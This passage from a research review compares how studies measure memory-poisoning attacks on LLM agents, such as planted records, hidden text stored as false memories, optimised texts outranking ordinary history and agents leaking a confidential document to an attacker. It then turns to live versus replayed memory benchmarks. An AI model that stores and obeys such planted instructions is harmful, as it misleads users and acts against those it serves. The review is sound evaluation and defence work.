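When the agent saw the text in a full run, attacks succeeded about as often as they did with edited records. The largest gap in the ten comparisons was 4 percentage points. For one attack on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate was 17.9% in full runs where the agent saw the text and 19.5% with edited records. The full-run rate fell to 13.5% when runs in which the agent never opened the page were included. The edited records therefore gave a fair estimate of how often attacks succeed once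 the agent sees the text, but for this attack the rate across all full runs was about a third lower than that estimate.

This result makes sense for a memory system that copies everything. An edited record lacks only the agent's reaction to the text, and agents almost never acted on the instructions during the first task. The result is weak evidence about systems like Mem0, which would rewrite the record before storing it. Most of the success rates were below 7%, so a 2-point difference can be large in relative terms.

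The comparison doesn't cover the study's highest success rates either. Zou and colleagues reported rates of 32.5% for GPT-5-mini and 23.4% for GPT-5.2 when the second website malfunctioned by losing clicks and garbling typed text. Without these disturbances, the same attack's rates were 3.6% and 6.4%. All the disturbed runs used edited records, while the full runs had no disturbances and didn't include GPT-5.2. The researchers also paired tasks on similar subjects and placed the old record in the context window themselves. They argue that retrieval would have found it, but they didn't test this.

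### Stored by the agent, or planted in its own words?

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues let the models decide what to store and used planted memories only in the later stages.

In the storage test, a user asks a question about a document that contains an attacker's hidden text. The test used 700 combinations of document and false memory, with documents from sources including news articles, court cases and computer code. In 500 of them, the false memory was about the user's beliefs, preferences or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, such as where it sends a file.

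How often false memories were stored depended heavily on the model, how memories were saved, and the attack. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories in the first group and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. When a separate memory manager read the conversation and decided what to keep, the rates fell to 75.0% and 13.6%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a different company's assistant. An existing attack that hides the false memory in a fake user review got GPT-5.4 to store it in 3.0% of cases, compared with 99.4% for the new attack.

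The researchers then tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The target memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. The 25 cases came from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these numbers don't measure how often attacks in general get a memory stored. In the laboratory, Sonnet stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions. The website test does support the claim that the laboratory versions, which relied partly on leaked or reconstructed system prompts, were close enough to the real products for a successful attack to work on both.

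For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model outright to save the false memory, then planted the wording it produced. They considered it unrealistic to plant the attacker's original sentences, because models paraphrase what they store. If a model refused, they used the wording of a more compliant model. Sonnet agreed to save only 56.5% of the memories about agent actions, so for the rest it was tested with records that another model had written.

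The next table gives the results for these memories when a separate model chose which records to retrieve. The last row gives end-to-end rates, and the ranges cover six models.

| | Beliefs and preferences, related request | Beliefs and preferences, unrelated request | Agent actions, related request | Agent actions, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
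| Used once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| End to end | 41–74% | 0–1% | 3–66% | 0–5% |

When a request is unrelated to the planted memory, the agent rarely retrieves or uses that memory, so the end-to-end rates are close to zero. A planted memory about file uploads is a serious problem when the user asks for help with files, but has little effect on a request for a recipe. An evaluator who tests only related requests will get a rate that applies to a small part of what users ask.

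For the related requests about agent actions, planting memories overstates the risk much more for Sonnet than for GPT-5.4. Sonnet retrieves and uses a planted memory in about 94% × 60% = 56% of cases. But it stored only 6.5% of these memories itself, so its end-to-end rate can hardly exceed 6.5%, and planting overstates its risk by a factor of almost nine or more. GPT-5.4 retrieves and uses a planted memory in 98% × 83% = 81% of cases, and it stored 97% of such memories itself, so accounting for storage lowers its rate only slightly.

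Multiplying all three rates for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate for any model was 66%. Records stored during an attack may have less influence than those a model saved on request, but the samples also differed, so the gap is only weak evidence of this.

### Does a stored record lead to action?

Dash and colleagues tested whether agents stored a harmful instruction and whether that stored instruction then affected a later session. They ran the 3,240 test cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After the first session, another language model checks whether the harmful instruction is in memory. If it is, a new session begins with a related request, and the same kind of check shows whether the agent's response reflects the instruction. Their "attack success rate" measures only storage, so it isn't comparable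 with the success rates of Wang and colleagues, which count final answers.

The second rate covers exactly the cases that passed the first stage, so multiplying the two rates gives the end-to-end rate for this benchmark. The products in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: stored | Used once stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Used once stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
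| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False account of a past task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| False step in a reusable procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

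OpenClaw has no entry in the last row because it doesn't write such procedures.

On OpenClaw, a command that waits for the user's agreement gets into memory almost four times as often as a direct one, but leads to about the same number of harmful responses, because records from direct commands are much more likely to influence the agent later. The benchmark doesn't show whether this is due to the wording of the records, the instructions themselves, or something else. A single planted record couldn't represent every type of attack, since the rate at which the agent uses stored records ranges from 6% to 44% across attack types, even with the same model.

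The two agents also read their memory differently. Hermes places its stored memory in the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. Pasting a record into the system prompt is therefore close to what Hermes already does. On OpenClaw, it skips the search step, where the agent often fails to look for the record or to find it.

MPBench also uses a shortcut for email, Slack messages and web pages. Dash and colleagues gave the agent this content as a labelled block of external data, with instructions to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would open the page or message through a tool and might not get such a label. They say the method of delivery doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but also list it as a limitation. The storage rates could be higher without the warning, or lower if the agent sometimes failed to open the message.

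Leong's tests of storage and action covered 29 hosted versions of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leong counted a run as storage if the record read back from memory after the first session contained the attacker's email address, however the record was worded. Seven models then sent the confidential document to the attacker in at least 9 of 10 runs, and 11 more did so in some runs. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the rule. Even closely related models differed, with GPT-5 leaking the document in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10.

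Three models never leaked the document when the user wanted only a draft, but they leaked it at least sometimes when asked to send an email, so Leong doesn't treat storing a poisoned record without acting on it as a stable trait of any model. Counting poisoned records is therefore no substitute for testing what the agent does with them.

### When planting gives the wrong answer

Direct writing overstates the risk most for agents that are good at keeping harmful text out of memory. In Wang and colleagues' main set-up, a separate system managed memory, and an attack succeeded in 88% of tests on an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions. When they attacked Hermes, where Opus also chose what to store, it saved the harmful record in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%. With Qwen3-max, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. Qwen was the least vulnerable of seven models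 in the first test but tied for most vulnerable in the second, while Opus went from third most vulnerable to least. The first test would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing a model for Hermes. However, the two set-ups differed in more than who wrote the records, so the write path may not account for the whole change.

A planted record also can't be used to test defences that work when the agent stores a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve the system prompt's instructions about what to remember. With the new prompt, the share of false beliefs and preferences that GPT-5.4 stored fell from 99.4% to zero, and reached only 2.6% after the researchers adapted the attack. A test that starts with the false memory already in place would miss this improvement. Repeating the test hundreds of times would measure more precisely what happens after storage, but not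 whether the agent would have stored the memory.

Planting a record without its source can understate the risk. In one of Leong's experiments, removing the agent's tool for recalling stored facts stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. But three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, tested on a cloud service, went back to the document collection, found the attacker's instructions again and leaked the document in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. If the shop's assistant learned the €500 rule from a help page, that page is probably still online, and the assistant may open it again to check. An evaluator who plants the record without the page will miss any wrong payouts that come from rereading it. If the page has since been corrected, leaving it out makes the assistant look worse than it is, because the assistant can't find the correction.

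Sometimes the planted record has a form that the agent wouldn't produce. Sonnet rejected more than two-fifths of the false memories about agent actions, even when the user appeared to ask it to save them. If another model writes those records instead, a test can accurately measure how often Sonnet uses them, but Sonnet may never have such records in memory when it writes its own. In a product with a separate memory manager, however, another model always writes the records, so testing with another model's wording is realistic, provided the memory manager's model wrote it.

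## Does a planted record still matter when memory is full of ordinary history?

Suppose the wrong €500 rule is in the assistant's memory, in words the assistant could have written itself. In a test memory with three records, a refund request will almost certainly retrieve the rule. After a year of refunds, complaints and late deliveries, the memory may hold hundreds of other records that fit the request better.

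### How records compete

Many memory systems score every record for similarity to the request, usually by comparing embeddings, and return the k records with the highest scores, where k is a fixed number. The table uses invented scores for the request "My lamp arrived broken, can I have my €140 back?", with k = 3.

| Record | Similarity | Rank in a new store | Rank after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
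| "€140 refunded for broken lamp after manager's approval" | 0.81 | – | 1 |
| "Broken lamp replaced, customer kept the old one" | 0.74 | – | 2 |
| "Refunds above €100 need a manager's approval" | 0.66 | – | 3 |
| "Refunds up to €500 need no approval" (planted) | 0.62 | 1 | 4 |
| "Lamps take five days to deliver" | 0.48 | 2 | 5 |
| "Customer prefers email" | 0.21 | 3 | 6 |

The planted record keeps its score but falls from first place to fourth, so it never reaches the model. If k were 5, it would be retrieved along with the correct rule and a note about a manager approving a similar refund, and the model would have a reason to doubt it.

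A simple model shows how quickly a record can disappear. Say each of n ordinary records has a chance p of beating the planted one for a given request, independently of the others. Retrieval returns the planted record if fewer than k of them do:

P(retrieved) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

With k = 5 and p = 1%, the planted record comes back 99.7% of the time from a store with 100 ordinary records, but only 2.9% of the time from a store with 1,000. If the ordinary records are about unrelated matters and p is one in 100,000, 1,000 of them make almost no difference. Real records aren't independent, since one faulty batch of lamps could add fifty nearly identical notes in a week.

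### Six hospital records

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, a query-only attack. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) retested it on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attacker wants the agent to look up the wrong patient.

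In the baseline, the memory store starts empty. The attacker sends two queries about a patient, and then an innocent user asks how long that patient last stayed in intensive care. In the more realistic version, the store already holds six harmless records, four about general health questions and two about the same patient. The agent retrieves up to three records in both versions.

| Model | Measure | Empty store | Six earlier records |
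|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Attack succeeds | 62% | 6.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | "Injection success" | 100% | 26.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack succeeds | 52.94% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "Injection success" | 100% | 99.95% |

For GPT-4o-mini, six earlier records were enough to make the planted record less likely to be retrieved and less likely to be followed once retrieved. With an empty store, the planted record was always in the retrieved context, which is what injection success means here, and the model followed it 62% of the time. With the six earlier records, it was retrieved in about a quarter of tests, and the model followed it in about a quarter of those (6.67 / 26.67).

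The ranking method probably explains much of this. The agent compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If a planted query consists of the user's exact question plus an 80-character instruction, its distance from the question is 80. A harmless question about the same patient that differs by only 30 characters ranks above it. Doubling the number of attack queries to four made no significant difference, which the researchers also attributed to edit distance. Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings, and their attack removes the added instruction step by step until the stored query looks normal. The planted queries in the retest still contained an instruction, so they were easier to outrank.

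Retrieving more records helped the attacker. With 3, 5 and 10 records retrieved, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 6%, 20% and 38% of tests, and the planted record was in the context in 26%, 50% and 100%. Retrieving 10 records always included the planted one because the memory held only ten, six from earlier and four from the attack queries. The success rate was still well below 62%, which suggests that the correct examples in the context also made the attack less effective.

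Llama seems to have resisted the attack in a different way. With 10 records retrieved, the attack succeeded in 27.27% of tests. Injection success stayed near 100%, so the planted record apparently kept reaching the model, which followed the correct examples instead. This is less certain than the result for GPT-4o-mini, because Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues treat injection success as acceptance into memory when they discuss Llama. Edit distance also doesn't depend on the language model, so two models with the same store and the same question should retrieve the same records. Either the measure or the contents of the store probably differed between the two models.

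The retest covers one pair of patients, six earlier records and two small, older models. The number of runs is unclear. The researchers wrote 50 versions of the attack, but 50 runs can't produce a rate of 6.67%, and a rate of 99.95% would take about 2,000 runs. The researchers expect a real hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to attack. The difficulty would depend on how many of those records concern the same patient and a similar question.

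Dong and colleagues had already varied the amount of ordinary history. They mixed 15 attack queries for each victim with 25 to 100 harmless queries unrelated to the victim. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless queries to 31.1% with 100. The drop was smaller on eICU, another hospital database (95.6% to 88.9%), and on a shopping site (98.9% to 97.8%). The researchers suspect that questions about MIMIC-III are so short and alike that harmless ones easily crowd out the planted records. In the simple model above, p is higher for MIMIC-III than for the other two.

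Records planted in other attacks compete for the same places. When Dong and colleagues first planted records against one victim and then attacked another, the success rate against the second fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU.

### What *MemoryDojo* adds

The hospital agents answered separate questions, but Yang and colleagues had an agent work through long series of tasks, which they call trajectories, and followed a planted text from one session to the next. Their benchmark has 155 trajectories built from 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks taken from AgentDojo, an older benchmark for attacks hidden in tool results.

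Each task is one session, and all sessions in a trajectory share a memory store. The planted text appears in one tool result, normally in the first session, and contains an instruction to do something easy to recognise later, such as make a small bank transfer or recommend a particular hotel. Yang and colleagues then check whether any of the text is in the store, whether later searches return it, and whether the agent follows the instruction.

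The trajectories come in three collections:

- 93 stay within one domain, such as banking, and contain 3 to 35 sessions each.
- 31 switch between all four domains and contain 5 to 60 sessions each.
- 31 use the same tasks as the cross-domain collection, but start only after the memory system has processed 38 to 62 recorded conversations, about 48 on average.

The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna in all three collections. In the first, storage was rarely the obstacle except with Mem0, which kept any part of an unoptimised text in only 60.75% of trajectories.

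Measuring the effect of ordinary history requires comparing the third collection with the second, which has the same tasks but no earlier conversations. Comparing it with the first would mix the effect of history with that of task domain, because a text about bank transfers has less influence when the user is planning a trip. With the Memora memory system and no history, for instance, the agent followed the text in 24% of later tasks in the text's own domain and in 3% of those outside it. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the second and third collections used optimised texts.

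| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieve the text: no history | With history | Later tasks in which the agent follows it: no history | With history | Trajectories affected: no history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
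| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Ordinary history in memory lowered every figure in the table, but four of the five systems were still affected. With Memora, the agent followed the planted text at least once in 45.16% of trajectories.

The share of tasks in which the agent follows the text is again a product. For Memora with history, retrieval returned some of the text in 44.18% of later tasks, and the agent then followed it in 12.03% of those:

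44.18% × 12.03% = 5.3%

The retrieval figure covers all later tasks, including those in trajectories where the text was never stored, so it already includes the first two factors of the end-to-end rate, P(written) and P(retrieved | written). Without history, the same calculation is 74.42% × 11.34% = 8.4%. The agent was about as likely to follow retrieved text with history as without it, so the whole drop came from retrieval. The same is true of A-MEM. With Mem0, the agent also followed retrieved text less often, in 13% of cases with history and 17% without.

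Letta changed the most, going from the highest share of affected tasks without history to none with it. Each series of tasks ran once for each of four attack goals, giving 2,596 later tasks, and Letta retrieved some of the text in about 206 of them. At the earlier rate of 25.67%, the agent would have followed it in about 53, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Letta keeps a core section of memory that the agent always sees, and in the runs without history the text's influence hardly faded over more than 30 sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affect what Letta promotes to this core section and how it summarises new information. The agent still answered 65% of the questions about the old conversations correctly, so its memory had not stopped working.

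Letta would have ranked last for safety in a comparison of memory systems with nearly empty stores, but first in one with full stores. There is also no standard correction for missing history. When ordinary history was absent, the test overstated the share of affected tasks by a factor of 1.6 for Memora and 2.5 for Mem0.

For a company deciding whether to use such an agent, the share of affected trajectories may matter more than the share of affected tasks. With Memora, 45% of trajectories were affected. If each later task had carried an independent 5.3% risk of a harmful action, about 59% of trajectories of these lengths would have been affected, so the harmful actions were concentrated in some trajectories.

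These studies define "injection success" differently. Yang and colleagues count an insertion as successful if the record is in the store, and this rate stayed above 95% for four systems with history and at 48% for Mem0. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' 26.67% is the rate at which the record appears in the retrieved context. Dong and colleagues count an injection as successful if the agent produces the desired false reasoning in reply to an attack query. All three abbreviate their measure as ISR, but the numbers are not comparable.

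### Whose history was it?

The recorded conversations came from LongMemEval-S, a dataset for testing the memory of chat assistants, and the agent hadn't taken part in any of them. In one, a user asks for documentaries similar to some they have enjoyed. If the agent had spent those 48 sessions on bank transfers and travel bookings, its memory would be full of payments, addresses and its own earlier decisions. More of these records would resemble the later tasks, so a planted text might face stronger competition.

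It is a little surprising that conversations about documentaries cut retrieval so much. One possible reason is that most tasks in these trajectories lie outside the planted text's domain. A casual chat about holidays, for example, could easily match a request about hotels better than a planted text about payments does.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which the earlier history was the agent's own. They inserted optimised texts halfway through the single-domain trajectories, after the agent had completed several tasks. When the text arrived at this point instead of in the first session, the share of later tasks in which the agent followed it fell from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta, from 44.0% to 31.9% with A-MEM, from 29.8% to 23.4% with Memora and from 9.3% to 4.5% with Graphiti. It rose from 21.0% to 25.0% with Mem0.

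This supports the finding that history weakens a planted text in most systems, and Letta is again the most sensitive. The comparison is imperfect because a text inserted halfway has fewer tasks left to influence, and the mix of those tasks is different.

The number of records a system retrieves also varies more than a single k suggests. A-MEM returned 5 notes, including linked ones, and Mem0 returned up to 20 results. Memora can also follow links from the facts it finds to the sessions they came from. In one example, none of the 12 facts its search returned contained the planted text, but the text reached the agent because a harmless fact was linked to the session where the agent had first seen that text.

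### Can a stronger text win the competition?

An attacker can prepare a text that is easier to retrieve or harder to ignore. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise their texts repeatedly, using a description of the memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. The table compares the original and optimised texts in the single-domain trajectories, where no conversations preceded the tasks.

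| Memory system | Retrieved: original | Optimised | Followed once retrieved: original | Optimised | Followed in all later tasks: original | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 93% | 23% | 47% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 31% | 23% | 30% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 65% | 72% | 24% | 64% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 72% | 14% | 29% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 93% | 24% | 32% | 20% | 30% |

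Except with Mem0, retrieval changed little, and most of the gain came from the agent obeying the text more often. These results don't show how much an optimised text would recover in a full store, where retrieval is the main obstacle. But optimised texts also left more copies in later records, which gives them more chances of being retrieved. Among tasks where the agent retrieved some of the text, it retrieved at least one later copy in 37% to 63%, compared with 18% to 40% for the original texts.

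Whether the agent follows the optimised text also depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, the agent retrieved some of the text in every later task but followed it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini and Graphiti, it retrieved the text in 38% of later tasks and followed it in 0.3%.

There is better evidence that a prepared text can outrank ordinary records in larger stores. Wang and colleagues started each store with 2,000 harmless records. Harmful content without its trigger phrase got into memory in 87% to 100% of attempts but never ranked first for any test question. With word-for-word storage, their optimised record ranked first for 92% to 100% of questions containing the trigger. It ranked first for more than 95% of such questions when they varied the number of harmless records from 1,000 to 7,000.

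A planted record that often fails to rank first for attack questions can still do damage if the agent retrieves it for harmless ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MINJA's record ranked first for only 45% of the attack questions put to a personal assistant and 36% of those put to a financial agent. But accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% to 46% for the assistant and from 87% to 44% for the financial agent. The researchers explain that MINJA's text resembles ordinary records closely enough that the agents retrieve it for harmless questions too.

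*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* presents PipePoison, an attack that optimises storage, retrieval and use together. By default, the target's store holds 1,000 ordinary records, including the correct answers to the test questions. PipePoison changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 67% to 73% of tests across four set-ups. When the researchers varied the store from 100 to 3,000 records, retrieval fell from 99% to 77% in the set-up with the largest drop, but the attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of tests with 3,000 records. Reducing k, the number of records retrieved, from 5 to 1 lowered success more, to between 34% and 39%, while raising it to 9 added little.

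If a plain sentence has no effect in a full store, that is reasonable evidence about a rule the assistant picked up by accident, but weak evidence about an attacker who has worked on the wording. Such an attacker does face a trade-off between getting a text stored and getting it retrieved. Across four earlier attacks and four memory systems, rewording texts to improve retrieval reduced the share that got into memory from 59.4% to 47.3%.

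Planted records also become harder to retrieve when they go through the memory system's write path. In PipePoison, retrieval found attack texts 93.1% of the time when they were put straight into the store, and 77.9% of the time after the memory system had processed them. An evaluator who fills a store with realistic history but writes the planted record in by hand therefore still gives that record an advantage.

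Planted text can face competition before it reaches memory. In the PipePoison tests, a tool returned the planted text as one of several items. As the number of items rose from 1 to 10, the share of planted texts that got into memory fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, and the attack's success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%.

The topic of the later records also matters. In one experiment, the memory system gave older records less weight, and the agent completed 100 more sessions after storing the planted text. The attack succeeded in 57% to 66% of tests when the new records were unrelated to the attack, and in 49% to 59% when they were related. A system that looked for contradictory records and merged them lowered the success rate further, to between 41% and 48%.

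## Do results on replayed conversations hold when the agent holds the conversation itself?

Many memory benchmarks replay conversations the agent never had. Examples include LongMemEval (the source of the old chats in Yang and colleagues' tests), LoCoMo (very long chats spread over many sessions) and PersonaMem (users whose preferences change).

Replaying the same conversations makes scores easy to compare, but in real use an assistant's own replies partly determine what ends up in its memory. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken. One assistant asks where to send a replacement and learns that she has moved. Another apologises and refunds the money, so it never learns about the move. In a replay, both assistants read a conversation held by a third, so an evaluator can't tell which of them would have found out the new address.

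An assistant's wording matters too. If it replies "So you've moved to Leeds and want evening deliveries", its write path gets a second, clearer copy of something the customer mentioned in passing. An 800-word reply on lamp care makes the same fact harder to pick out later. Each reply also influences what the customer writes next.

### Live conversations with a known answer key

Cheng and colleagues designed *AMemGym* so that each assistant holds its own conversations but evaluators still know the right answers. They prepare everything except the talk itself in advance:

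1. They draw a user from a pool of 100,000 invented personas. A language model writes ten questions this user might ask at any time and lists the personal facts that a good answer depends on.
2. The model gives each fact a starting value and changes some of the facts over ten periods, with a life event to explain each change.
3. It writes opening lines for the user that imply the current facts without stating them outright.
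4. It writes a separate answer for each combination of facts. An answer counts only if a language model can tell from it which combination it belongs to.

In one example, the user hosts a monthly bridge evening and wants ideas to keep it fresh. The guests are mostly over 50 at first, but some young adults join later, and the best answer is then to pair experienced players with younger ones. The assistant's memory still says "mostly 50 plus", and the assistant picks the wrong option.

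GPT-4.1 plays the user, opening each session with a prepared line and then continuing the conversation. The standard version has 20 users and 200 multiple-choice questions. The assistant answers all 200 at each of 11 points in time, giving 2,200 answers in total. Two annotators from the research team checked samples. They rated the opening lines 99.1% for how clearly they conveyed the facts and found the later conversation 99.2% consistent with those facts. One annotator agreed with the answer key on 96 of 100 questions, and the other on 94.

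All the models scored above 80% when they received the relevant facts along with the question, but most eventually fell below half of that when they had to remember the facts from the conversations. A harder version of the test, with twice as many periods, three facts per question instead of two, and longer conversations, roughly halved the memory scores of the two models tested on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.269 to 0.137 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0.203 to 0.104, on a scale where 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect memory.

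Cheng and colleagues also asked the assistants about individual facts to find out where memory failed. Failures to store facts and failures to recall them both became more common as the conversations went on. Assistants that updated their memory less often, or kept more recent messages in the context window, had more trouble recalling facts, possibly because the recent messages and the stored records competed. The live setting also let an assistant revise its own instructions about what to remember. After several rounds of feedback, one memory design's score improved from 0.172 to 0.197.

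### Live scores against replayed scores

For the replay, Cheng and colleagues took the conversations GPT-4.1 had held as the assistant and fed them to all the other assistants. The users, facts and questions stayed the same. The first table covers ten memory set-ups, all using GPT-4.1 mini. The three numbers in brackets are the number of messages between memory updates, the minimum number of recent messages kept in context, and the number of records retrieved.

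| Memory set-up | Live | Replay | Live rank | Replay rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts (2, 4, 30) | 0.291 | 0.253 | 1 | 4 |
| Extracted facts (2, 8, 30) | 0.278 | 0.271 | 2 | 2 |
| Extracted facts (2, 4, 10) | 0.275 | 0.273 | 3 | 1 |
| Extracted facts (4, 4, 30) | 0.262 | 0.229 | 4 | 7 |
| Extracted facts (2, 0, 30) | 0.261 | 0.262 | 5 | 3 |
| Extracted facts (2, 4, 50) | 0.251 | 0.248 | 6 | 5 |
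| Extracted facts (8, 4, 30) | 0.233 | 0.221 | 7 | 8 |
| Raw text, searched (2, 4, 30) | 0.227 | 0.241 | 8 | 6 |
| Whole conversation in context | 0.203 | 0.198 | 9 | 10 |
| Running notes in context | 0.172 | 0.199 | 10 | 9 |

The second table compares eight models that simply keep the whole conversation in their context window.

| Model | Live | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.336 | 0.339 |
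| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.327 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.269 | 0.204 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.244 | 0.214 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.152 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.149 | 0.164 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that replay can mislead people who are choosing or tuning a memory system, and that live evaluation is necessary. They accept replay as a stand-in for live evaluation when comparing models, with exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

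### Does replay pick the wrong system?

The rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between live and replayed results is 0.79 for the ten memory set-ups (Σd² = 34, giving 1 − 204/990) and about 0.9 for the eight models. Live and replayed tests put 36 of the 45 pairs of memory set-ups in the same order. Ten set-ups and eight models are too few to show that replay works better for models, since the rough 95% intervals are 0.33 to 0.95 for the set-ups and 0.55 to 0.98 for the models.

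The comparison should also exclude GPT-4.1, one of the eight models, because it produced the replayed conversations. Its identical scores are not evidence about replaying conversations a model didn't produce. The correlation for the other seven models is 0.96.

The correlation of 0.79 somewhat overstates how useful replay is, because part of it comes from telling quite different designs apart. Among the seven versions that extract facts, where a developer would be tuning settings, it drops to 0.61. Replay would also mislead the developer about two of the three settings. Keeping four recent messages works better live than keeping none or eight, but on replay it is the worst of the three choices. Retrieving 30 records works better live than retrieving 10 or 50, but on replay 10 is best. Frequent memory updates give better results in both.

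A developer who chose the set-up with the best replay score, 0.273, would get 0.275 live. The best live score was 0.291, so relying on replay loses 0.016, or about 5% of the best score. Picking one of the ten set-ups at random would give 0.245 on average, so choosing by replay still achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain over a random pick. Choosing a model by replay loses nothing, because Claude Sonnet 4 scores highest both in replay and live.

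Some of these differences may be noise. When Cheng and colleagues ran the live test five times on four of the models, the memory scores had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.010. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so a gap must exceed about 0.009 for the steadiest model, or 0.028 for the least steady, to be more than two standard deviations. Five of the ten gaps between live and replay are large enough if the memory set-ups vary as little as the steadiest model, but only two are if they vary as much as the least steady one. The loss of 0.016 lies between the two thresholds, so it may or may not be real.

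The repeated runs don't settle this, because none of them used a memory system with separate storage. Cheng and colleagues do report a second live score for what appears to be the top set-up, 0.296 instead of 0.291, which suggests a fairly small spread. But they give only one replay score for it, and the set-up belongs to both series in which choosing by replay score led to the wrong choice. If its replay score had been 0.280 instead of 0.253, choosing by replay score would have given the right winner and the right value for both settings. Repeating that replay run several times would be the easiest way to check the paper's conclusion.

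The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is more reliable. The model averaged 0.258 over five live runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010, which is still 0.054 above its replay score. All three Gemini models did better with their own conversations than with GPT-4.1's, by 0.010 to 0.065. Perhaps they restate facts in a form that is easier for them to use later, but the scores alone can't show that. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with GPT-4.1's conversations, so replay can overstate a model's live performance as well as understate it.

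Memory designs also compare differently on replayed and live conversations. Keeping running notes in context scores about the same as keeping the whole conversation on replay (0.199 against 0.198), but clearly worse when the agent holds the conversation itself (0.172 against 0.203).

### How live is the live test?

The simulated user reveals the facts that matter only in its prepared opening lines. After that, its instructions forbid it to mention them, even if the assistant asks. An assistant that asks the bridge player how old the guests are, for example, gets no useful reply. The live test therefore measures the effect of an assistant's wording and the length of its replies, but hardly measures whether it asks good questions. The difference between live and replayed scores might be larger if the user answered such questions.

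The results barely changed when DeepSeek-V3 played the user instead of GPT-4.1, but this is less impressive because both models read out the same opening lines and neither could add any of the tracked facts. The agreement doesn't show that real customers would produce similar scores, since they may contradict themselves or mention a change of address weeks late.

Price is a weak argument for replay here. GPT-4.1 costs about $0.17 per simulated user, and testing GPT-4.1 as the assistant costs about $13. Cheng and colleagues call the difference negligible, but they count only the user's side, not the assistant's replies.

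### When the agent's actions decide what there is to remember

The agent has much more influence over its own history in *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It plays 15 text adventures and a survival game with pictures, and a program turns the log of each game into about 80 questions. Typical questions are how many wooden swords the player had at step 120 or what it did four steps before it first slept. The program computes the answers from the game's internal data, so nobody has to annotate each new history by hand.

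In one condition, each agent answers questions about the game it has just played. In the other, GPT-4.1 plays each text adventure once, and all the agents answer questions about that game. GPT-4.1 isn't one of the models being tested, so no model gets its own history back. This avoids the problem with GPT-4.1 in the conversation study.

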